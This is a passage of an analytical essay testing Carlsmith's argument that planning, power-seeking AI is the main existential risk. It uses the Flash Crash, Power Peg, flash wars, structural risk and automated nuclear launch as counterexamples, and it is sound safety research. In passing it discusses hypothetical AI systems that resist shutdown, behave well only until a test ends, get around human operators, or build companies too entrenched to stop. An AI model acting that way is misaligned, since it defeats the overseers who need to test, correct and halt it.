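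Planning alone is also not enough for the danger he has in mind. In the 2025 essay, he adds that a power-seeking system must care about the consequences of its actions over a long enough period to gain power and use it. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task might find extra computing power helpful but have no time to get it by hacking. A program with four hours to sell 1,000 shares is in a similar position. Seeking power must also look better to the system, all things considered, than its best alternative.

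Power Peg did not acquire shares in order to do something with them, although some of its behavior looked like seeking power. It helped build up billions of dollars of positions, went far beyond the limit on its account, and kept running while staff searched for the cause. But it had no representation of what owning the shares would make possible, and it did nothing to get itself restarted after staff disabled it.

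Carlsmith's original report already includes this restriction, so he didn't add it to explain away the crashes. The narrower claim could still be false. Suppose a firm trains thousands of trading programs and always keeps those that end the day with the most capital. It might end up with programs that acquire capital, data and computing power by something like habit, without predicting how these would be useful. Such a program would be a much better counterexample than Power Peg.

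Carlsmith leaves some room for this possibility in another footnote, where he says that one might restate his argument with less emphasis on agency and more on how behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations. He still thinks the argument is strongest when it relies on planning. That seems right, because a habit gives us less reason than planning does to expect power-seeking in situations unlike the ones where the system learned the habit.

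### Is planning a poor guide to which systems need oversight?

The crashes might leave Carlsmith's argument intact and still show that regulators shouldn't use planning to decide which systems to supervise. A regulator who had examined only planning programs in 2010 would have spent time on programs that calculate a careful selling schedule and ignored the 9% rule, stop-loss orders and the disused Power Peg code on Knight's servers. Even a regulator who inspected every program individually could have missed the combined effect of their responses.

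Several writers on AI cite the Flash Crash when discussing the risks of many agents interacting. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025) warns of similar cascades among millions or billions of AI agents, "each doing exactly what it's meant to". *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) classes such cascades as "destabilising dynamics", a separate category from the undesirable traits that individual agents might acquire.

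*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how a cascade could happen in ordinary shopping. If a million people used AI agents that watched the same prices, one seller's small price cut could make a large share of the agents switch to it at once. If the seller then raised the price because of the sudden demand, the agents could all react to that too. Bank runs and flash crashes are familiar, but feedback this fast and on this scale would be new outside high-frequency trading.

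There is some evidence that AI companies have neglected this kind of risk. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) sorted the companies' safety papers by topic and found none that was mainly about multi-agent safety. But it also notes that DeepMind has a team working on game theory and multi-agent systems, and that senior people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind sit on the board of a foundation that supports relevant research. None of this shows that the planning criterion caused the lack of papers.

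Experts disagree about how distinct multi-agent risks are from other AI risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, gives them a separate category. One respondent suspected that people would lose track of millions of autonomous agents and the patterns that emerge from their interactions. Another comment described multi-agent systems as more a catalyst of other risks than a risk in their own right.

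But Carlsmith never offered planning as a rule for deciding what to supervise. The criterion can be good for identifying the risk it was meant for without covering these crashes, though it would be a mistake to supervise programs using that criterion alone. To prevent another Flash Crash, regulators need to know how similarly programs respond to the same signals, how fast they act, and who will still buy when prices fall. Circuit breakers and position limits don't depend on whether a program plans.

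However, planning does affect which safeguards will work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* includes a control that lets an agent connect only to approved services. This would not have affected the 9% rule, which traded only in the market its owner intended. It matters much more for a program that can search for other ways to act. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) stresses that the programs that exploited the turmoil of 2010 were algorithms, not AI agents. It expects agents to have more flexible ways to exploit such situations, and possibly to trigger them deliberately.

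A planner could also be harder to switch off. Knight ended its runaway trading by disabling one program. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) points out that an AI agent might create other agents to help it, and that these might then have to be stopped too. At the time, there was no established way to tell when an agent had created others.

The crashes are a good reason not to use planning as the only test of whether a system needs oversight. They don't count against Carlsmith's argument, because he didn't say that systems without plans need no oversight.

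### Did people plan the trades?

Another response is that the crashes did involve planning, because people planned the trades. Someone at Waddell & Reed decided to sell 75,000 contracts and chose a program to do it, and Knight's programmers wrote Power Peg for a purpose.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, give this idea a precise form. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world in a different way. Their example is a mouse that can go left or right to look for cheese. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75. If it goes right, its chance of finding the cheese is:

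0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse goes left, its chance of getting the cheese is only 0.30. Suppose someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left. A mouse that is aware of the change will go left instead, and that makes it an agent.

A thermostat fails this test. If an engineer altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues think this is important because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

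Waddell & Reed and its selling program would probably pass the same test. The company had used more careful methods before, and would very likely have chosen one of them if it had known what the 9% rule would do on 6 May. The rule couldn't make that change by itself once conditions had deteriorated. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction between changes that people know about before they choose a policy and changes that come after the policy is fixed.

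The test also shows that the company was not aiming for the crash, although its plan led to it. The crash lowered the price of the contracts the company was selling, so the company would have adapted to avoid it. Navinder Sarao's plan comes closer to a plan for a crash, since he did want prices to fall, but nothing suggests that he was aiming for one.

Carlsmith classifies nations, corporations and other agent-like systems made up largely of people as "human", though he notes that this doesn't make them harmless. A trading firm with its software would therefore be a human planner with a tool, and his argument is about the tool. The designers' planning doesn't make the software a planner, just as it wouldn't make a thermostat one.

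### Is the market itself a planner?

The market as a whole might plan even if the programs in it don't. Carlsmith explicitly allows for planners made of many interacting systems that do not plan. In the 2025 essay he says that if someone builds an AI agent from modular parts, his discussion applies to the whole agent.

For example, three programs could handle the sale of 200 shares. One predicts that selling everything now will bring in $1,980 and that splitting the sale will bring in $1,990. A second picks the larger number, and a third sends the orders. Together they do everything the original planner did, even though none of them plans.

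Markets can also produce results that look planned. When frost destroys part of the coffee crop, the price rises, so people drink less coffee and growers elsewhere plant more, although nobody coordinates them. An observer could predict some of this by imagining a planner who wanted supply to match demand.

But a planner selects actions for their outcomes, and it is hard to find anything that selected the Flash Crash. In the example with three programs, the selection happens when the second program ranks $1,990 above $1,980. In the crash, some sales triggered others, and no known process compared crashing with not crashing and then chose the sales that led to the crash. The recovery is also evidence against a plan to crash the market. A system steering towards low prices should have pushed them down again after the five-second pause, but buyers returned and prices rose. If the market was steering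 towards anything, it was presumably reasonable prices, and in that case the crash was a failure of the plan.

Selection could also work over years, as firms keep profitable programs and drop the others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls such forces *selection pressures*, and includes among them the choices of developers, customers and regulators about which AI systems to keep using. These pressures probably favoured speed and small holdings, both of which mattered on 6 May, but they didn't necessarily favour crashes.

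Suppose two programs are alike except that one is faster, earns an extra $100 a day, and makes a crash slightly more likely. Over 250 trading days it earns $25,000 more, so other firms copy it for its everyday profits, and the extra crash risk is a side effect. If the faster program instead earned the whole $25,000 on the day of a crash, firms would be copying it because it profited from crashes, and over time they might fill the market with programs that cause them. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders behaved on 6 May much as they had on the three days before, which fits the side-effect explanation better.

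The simulated bubbles described by Dou and colleagues differ from these crashes because the profit came from the bubble itself, so learning favoured strategies that created one. The programs also had planning modules. If real trading programs learned to create bubbles this way, learning would have selected for the instability, and the case would be much closer to what the criterion is meant to capture.

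Selection alone is not planning, since natural selection has produced wings and eyes without predicting anything. A market that had selected for crash-causing programs would resemble a planner only if it could also find new ways to cause a crash when the old ones stopped working.

### Two selling rules and a halt

To see how much difference this ability makes, imagine two rules for reducing a fund's exposure to the stock market by selling index futures. One stops when the exchange halts trading and resumes when trading does. The other keeps finding ways to sell. When futures trading stops, it sells units of an index fund. When those stop trading too, it sells individual shares, and when the whole exchange closes, it arranges a private sale through a broker.

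A programmer could have made the persistent rule look like a planner by listing these three cases in advance, or by telling the program to send orders wherever trading is open. The rule's behavior in familiar halts is therefore very weak evidence that it plans, and we need to see what it does in halts that its programmer never considered.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this kind of comparison into a calculation. They describe a system either as a *device*, which maps inputs to outputs, or as an *agent*, which pursues a goal. If both descriptions are equally likely at the start, then:

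probability of agent = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent, and D is the probability of the same behaviour if the system is a device. They tried the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons. In the device description, the triangle's next move depended only on its last move and the square in front of it. In the agent description, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons. Some of its paths fitted the device description better, and others fitted the agent description better.

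To apply the method to the selling rules, suppose each halt leaves ten possible actions, one of them clearly best for the fund. A planner takes the best action 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. A device follows its instructions, but in an unfamiliar halt it has no relevant instruction, so each action has a 10% chance.

| Behaviour in three halts | A | D | Probability of agent |
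|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Best action each time, unfamiliar halts | 0.729 | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| Best action each time, halts on the programmer's list | 0.729 | 1 | 42% |
| Waits each time, as instructed | 0.000001 | 1 | Almost 0% |

Three successes in unfamiliar halts are strong evidence of planning, but in familiar halts they are slight evidence against it. This assumes that a device has no useful response to a new kind of halt. A rule that sent orders everywhere until one traded might succeed in many new situations without predicting anything. A good test would therefore include a bad option, such as a venue where the only buyer is offering one cent a share. A planner trying to get a reasonable price would avoid that venue, but the rule would sell there.

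If a program succeeded in enough different halts, that would also be evidence that it has a world model. Richens and colleagues discuss an earlier theorem by two of them, which shows that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. They add that adapting to such changes takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged environment. For example, E-mini and SPY prices normally move together, and a program can often exploit this without knowing which one moves the other. But that knowledge matters when the E-mini stops trading, because SPY may behave quite differently if it had only been following the E-mini.

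By Carlsmith's predictive standard, the persistent selling rule would count as a planner if treating it as one correctly predicted what it did in repeated unfamiliar halts. The part of AlphaGo that proposes moves can play well without searching ahead, and Orseau and colleagues point out that it is still much easier to describe by its goal of winning than by its long list of numerical settings. The selling rule could similarly be a trained network that compares no alternatives while it runs. It would then be a reactive policy by construction, but it could still count as a planner by the predictive standard.

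Orseau and colleagues consider a thermostat a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" describes it about as simply as "keep the room near this temperature". Carlsmith is surely right to exclude it, since attributing a goal to it adds no predictions. With the persistent rule, knowing the goal would let us predict actions that nobody could have read off a list.

We would also need to know what the goal was. Following Kenton and colleagues, an experimenter could test this by changing what selling achieves. Suppose the fund has already sold all its shares, so that selling more futures would increase its risk, and the experimenter gives the rule this information. If the rule stops selling, its goal was probably to reduce risk. If it keeps selling, its goal may have been simply to sell, or it may not have been planning at all.

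The boundary between reacting and planning will probably remain blurred. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) grades agency separately by how a system generates actions, how it models outcomes and how well it adapts. The scale for modelling outcomes runs from knowing only which things tend to occur together, to predicting what an action would change, to working out what would have happened if the system had acted differently. A selling rule would move up this scale if it could work out the effects of a sale in a market it has never used before, but not if it were just given a longer list of instructions.

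Even a selling rule that clearly planned would not necessarily seek power. It might model every trading venue in the world but not the people who impose halts. Carlsmith's argument would start to apply if the rule's options included persuading exchange staff to lift a halt, or making it harder for the fund's own staff to switch it off. Waddell & Reed's program was much more like the rule that waits. None of the accounts of 6 May describes it switching to another market during the five-second pause.

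## Could a cascade of non-planning systems become an existential catastrophe?

Carlsmith argues that a system that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and that it won't fight to keep that power when people try to stop it. He therefore finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice, contain and correct the harm before it reached an existential scale.

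This *containment argument* relies on the difference between passive damage and an active opponent. Contamination from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread and can't outwit the people cleaning it up. Knight Capital's Power Peg was also passive. It had no means of getting more money or access than Knight had given it, and its trading stopped once staff disabled SMARS.

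Carlsmith claims only that harm from non-planning systems is easier to contain, which allows for exceptions. People may give a reactive system enormous power from the start. Even if it does nothing to resist, they may fail to stop it in time or decide that the consequences of stopping it would be unacceptable.

### Why people could contain the market crashes

Four features of financial markets helped:

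- *Trading could stop.* An exchange could pause a market, and a firm could disable its own program.
- *Much of the damage was reversible.* Prices recovered, and exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades.
- *Somebody had authority over everyone involved.* Exchanges and regulators could impose the same rules on competing firms.
- *The failure stayed in one domain.* Power stations, hospitals and armies carried on as usual.

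Without a way to stop it, a cascade continues until nothing is left to sustain it or something counteracts it strongly enough. It can end quickly, as it did in the Treasury market in 2014, but nobody controls how much damage it does before then.

A quick end to the cascade is much less comforting if the damage is irreversible. Accenture's share price recovered within minutes in the 2010 flash crash, but stopping a cascade quickly would not restore a city that had already been bombed. Reversible failures also give people a chance to learn, as US regulators could by improving their rules after the crash. A catastrophe that ended civilisation would leave nobody able to make such improvements.

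If no one has authority over the participants, they have to agree among themselves to stop, and each may fear being the first. A failure that spreads across domains can also disable the people and equipment that would have contained it. The 1987 stock market crash did not disable the Federal Reserve, so it could still rescue the markets.

The Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 shows how one cause can defeat several protections. The plant had backup generators in case it lost outside power, and 30-foot walls in case of flooding. An earthquake cut the outside power and caused waves of more than 40 feet, which went over the walls and disabled 12 of the 13 generators.

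Even if all four features were missing, a cascade would be existential only if the systems involved controlled something that could kill or permanently disempower almost everyone, most obviously weapons.

### Flash war

Paul Scharre, of the Washington think tank CNAS, has taken the comparison between trading programs and weapons furthest. In CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, he uses the Flash Crash as an example of competing autonomous systems interacting faster than people can react. Competitors keep their algorithms secret, so nobody can test the combination in advance. Markets have regulators, but in war "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) calls the military equivalent a "flash war". The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law draws the same parallel and urges military leaders to learn from the safeguards financial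 regulators introduced.

Suppose every strike sets off two strikes in return. After three rounds of retaliation there have been 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 strikes. Those three rounds take an hour if the strikes are missiles that take 20 minutes to arrive, but only half a minute if they are cyberattacks and each round takes ten seconds. After two minutes of cyberattacks at that rate, there have been 8,191 strikes.

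Scharre acknowledged these physical limits in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He expects a missile exchange to last several hours and a ground invasion to take at least days, while a cyberconflict could unfold in minutes. People would therefore have more time to react to the most destructive weapons than traders had in the worst seconds of the 2010 flash crash, though perhaps not enough to work out what was happening.

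CNAS also describes a runaway weapon that attacks its own side until it runs out of ammunition, which is an example of Carlsmith's first reason. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In the first case, the system misidentified a British jet as a missile and the operator accepted the identification. In the second, an operator responding to a false missile alert made the battery ready to fire, apparently without realising that it would then fire automatically. Both crews died, but operators quickly regained control, and the errors did not spread to other batteries.

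Failures in a fully autonomous force might be less local, because thousands of weapons with the same software could all make the same mistake, whereas people in the same situation tend to make different ones. Many trading programs can similarly sell in response to the same signal.

The Flash Crash is good evidence that programs built by rivals can quickly produce a result that none of the rivals wanted. It is much weaker evidence about how far a war would escalate. It may make escalation seem easier to stop than it would be, because a falling price attracts buyers, and no equally automatic process stops two armies from fighting.

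Flash wars can involve planning systems or human decisions as well as reactive systems. A defence system that fires at whatever its sensors classify as an incoming missile can be purely reactive. But Scharre also imagines drone swarms that would probably need to plan, because they coordinate their attacks and adapt to the enemy as they fight. In a fictional flash war by Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons, and US and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange themselves.

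A purely reactive exchange should also be easier to stop. If each side's weapons fire only when attacked, either side can end the exchange by switching off its own weapons, although it will still be hit by strikes already launched. Commanders might refuse because they expect the enemy to exploit the pause, but then the obstacle is an opponent who plans, even if that opponent is human.

### Structural risk

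Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse leaves out a third kind, which they call *structural risk*. A technology can work as intended and be used by well-meaning people, yet still cause harm by changing their incentives.

Their historical example is the railways of 1914. Some historians think that interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into the First World War. This is disputed, but if they are right, a railway system that did not plan contributed to millions of deaths without malfunctioning.

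Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving. The Flash Crash supports this view. If Waddell & Reed had sold its contracts more slowly, that crash might not have happened, but the market would still have been vulnerable to another large order.

Their main AI example concerns nuclear deterrence, which depends on each country being able to retaliate after an attack. If AI made it possible to track another country's missiles and submarines, the tracked country might strike first for fear of losing them. The AI could be an image classifier that doesn't plan. The war would still start because a government predicted an attack and tried to pre-empt it. The example shows how AI that doesn't plan can make a catastrophe more likely, but it doesn't describe a cascade of such systems.

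Zwetsloot and Dafoe also show how incentives can defeat containment. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned that brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors. Containment failed even though the car did nothing to escape control.

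### Processes that don't depend on any one agent

The AI researcher Andrew Critch goes further in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which tells stories of human extinction that no single person or machine causes. A *robust agent-agnostic process* continues in much the same way no matter which agents carry out its parts. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, explains that roles, such as producer and consumer, account for the outcome better than the choices of particular firms do. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats the idea as essentially the same as structural risk.

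In one of Critch's stories, companies automate their management to negotiate and trade faster. The most automated companies increasingly trade with one another, until they no longer need people as workers or customers. By the time people agree that the companies are acting against human interests, the companies' factories are well defended and too closely tied to basic needs for anyone to shut them down. The companies eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to survive.

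The Flash Crash offers some support for explaining events by the roles participants play. If one high-frequency trader had not traded on 6 May, another would probably have bought and resold the same contracts. But the crash lasted only minutes, so it is weak evidence about whether a process could continue for years while people tried to stop it.

Critch's companies also plan. They negotiate, invest and protect their facilities, and they would need some strategic awareness to do this well. Critics of the story asked why an AI that really served the shareholders wouldn't warn the company's board. Critch answered that boards under competitive pressure would tell their systems to check in less often. That is a plausible way for planners to fail to cooperate, but it isn't an example of danger without planning.

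Reactive companies could exhaust a resource, as fishing fleets have done by following simple rules about where to fish. They would have more trouble resisting people who wanted to shut them down, because that takes more planning. They would have to anticipate what those people would try.

### Slow damage and a final trigger

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risk, where one abrupt event destroys humanity or its potential, from accumulative risk, where smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. These disruptions could include AI-generated misinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses.

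This idea is a better fit than Critch's story for danger without planning, because a recommendation system or a face-recognition program could contribute to a catastrophe without planning anything. Carlsmith's work doesn't quite fit the decisive view, though Kasirzadeh presents it as an example, because Carlsmith's premises add up the effects of many systems and he says he relies less than some writers on a very rapid escalation. He differs from Kasirzadeh mainly in expecting the catastrophe to come from systems that seek power.

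The Flash Crash followed a similar pattern on a small scale, in that the market was already weak when the large sale arrived. But the market soon recovered and regulators later strengthened it, whereas accumulation ends in collapse only if damage happens faster than repair.

Suppose a society's resilience starts at 100 and each disruption lowers it by 5 points. If people repair 4 points before the next disruption, resilience falls to 40 after 60 rounds, and a shock that once did little harm might now be fatal. If they repair all 5, resilience never drops below 95. Kasirzadeh does not specify where the critical threshold lies, so it is hard to say what evidence would show that a society was approaching it.

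Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to argue that debates about AI safety should consider more ways a catastrophe could happen. That seems reasonable, though considering more mechanisms doesn't make any of them likely.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) calls the Flash Crash a precedent for gradual loss of control because automated trading spread over years and then failed within minutes. This supports the idea that gradual adoption can make sudden failure possible.

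The flash crash doesn't support the rest of Chin's scenario, in which AI takes people's jobs, leaves them unable to afford basic necessities and so deprives them of their autonomy. Chin accepts that the crash killed no one and took away no one's autonomy. People could still pause trading, cancel trades and rewrite the rules, powers they lose in the scenario. The scenario also leaves open whether the AI systems plan. Chin's precedent for sudden loss of control, by contrast, is the 1973 military coup in Chile, which people planned.

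### The Flash Crash as a warning about AI agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites Kirilenko and colleagues' research on the crash to support the claim that errors which are tolerable in isolation can compound in a network of agents. But they found that high-frequency traders kept to roughly their usual pattern, so the crash is better evidence that ordinary behaviour can compound than that errors can.

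The report is mainly about advanced agents that adapt to one another, and it predicts that they will outcompete agents that don't adapt. Many of these adaptive agents would plan. But the report also notes that some dangers could come from agents' incompetence or vulnerabilities rather than their objectives, and a reactive system can also be incompetent or vulnerable.

*Visibility into AI Agents* mentions the crash as an example of a destabilising feedback loop, again in a discussion of agents that can plan and act over long periods. Its point about dependence is a stronger objection to the containment argument. An agent may be difficult to stop if other systems would then fail or its owner would fall behind competitors. Governments might come to rely on such agents for public services or essential infrastructure.

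A harmful system can stay in operation even if it does nothing to resist being replaced. Suppose a faulty system does $1 million of damage a day and replacing it would cost $50 million. A manager who thinks only about the coming month will leave it running, because a month of damage costs only $30 million. If every later manager reasons the same way, the system could run for years, although replacing it would have paid for itself in 50 days.

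### An automatic rule for launching missiles

An automatic nuclear launch triggered by a false alarm is the most convincing route to a purely reactive catastrophe, and a much simpler one than these scenarios. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, knew the system was new and thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Radar operators told him they could see nothing. He reported a malfunction, though he later put the chance of a real attack at about 50%. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

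Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* concludes that an autonomous system with the same information would have fired. That depends on the system, since one that required radar confirmation would have waited. But a government could easily have written a worse rule, such as launching everything if the satellites reported five launches.

If two hostile countries both had that rule, one false alarm would be enough to start a war. The first country's program would launch missiles in response to the false alarm, and the second's would correctly detect the attack and launch in return. Neither program would plan ahead or seek power. Nobody could recall the missiles or reverse the deaths, no authority could overrule both governments, and the damage would spread to supplies of food, electricity and medicine.

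Carlsmith's first reason isn't reassuring here, because people would already have given the rule control of a nuclear arsenal. His second would still hold, since the rule wouldn't resist being switched off, but it would help little because hardly anyone would have time to try. It is less certain that the war would be an existential catastrophe, because survivors might eventually rebuild.

Things that copy themselves are another difficult case for the containment argument. Carlsmith says that pathogens and computer viruses are closer to power-seeking AI than nuclear contamination is, but that they lack the relevant agency and intelligence. Still, they aren't confined to the power they start with. If every infected computer infects one more each hour, a single copy becomes nearly 17 million in a day. Bacteria can also evolve resistance to antibiotics without planning. A computer virus that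 doesn't change is easier to deal with, because a defence that works against one copy works against them all, whereas a planner could look for another way in.

### Stopping the rule before it runs

The best reply is that people can start containing the rule long before a false alarm. Somebody has to connect the satellites to the missiles, and the rule can't persuade them to do it. Engineers can test it with false alarms. Given the same inputs, it will respond the same way in a test as in use, whereas a planner with strategic awareness might behave well until the test was over. People also know in advance the most that the rule could destroy, because it can't acquire more weapons.

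Governments have taken some of these precautions. According to Scharre's interview with 80,000 Hours, US policy requires human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the same principle. France and Britain have made similar statements. Such commitments are hard to verify because inspectors can't easily see what another country's software does, the way they can count missile silos. Scharre points out that a country may want to keep the commitment anyway, since automating its own launches would endanger it too.

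The reply is less convincing when many systems interact. A country can test its own rule but not its enemy's, and fear of a faster enemy may push both to remove people from decisions. CNAS uses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to show how hard it can be to understand a complex system, even for the people running it. Although nobody was working against them, the operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was wrongly closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open.

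Purely reactive systems therefore seem able to cause a catastrophe, but mainly where people have already built something capable of causing one and then automated its use. A planner might start with much less power and find a way to get more. This supports Carlsmith's view that power-seeking systems are harder to contain, though people might still fail to contain systems that don't seek power.

### Evidence that would favour either side

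The case for a reactive catastrophe would be stronger if governments let warning systems launch nuclear weapons without human approval. It would also be stronger if failures in one domain, such as electricity, regularly disabled the systems needed to contain them, or if similar disruptions took longer and longer to repair. Lengthening repair times would be the clearest sign of accumulative risk.

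Frequent small failures that people quickly repair would support Carlsmith's view. According to CNAS, more than 1,000 circuit breakers tripped on US exchanges on one day in August 2015, and the stock market survived. Near misses like Petrov's are harder to interpret, because containment worked each time, but a long list of them would suggest that it had often come close to failing.

Researchers could separate the effect of planning from the effects of speed and firepower by running the same simulated conflict with planning agents and with rule-based systems. Both would have the same weapons and reaction times, and human operators would try to stop the fighting. If the rule-based systems escalated just as far and the operators failed just as often, planning would matter less than Carlsmith thinks. If the operators could stop the rule-based systems but the planning agents found ways around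 the operators, the result would support the containment argument.
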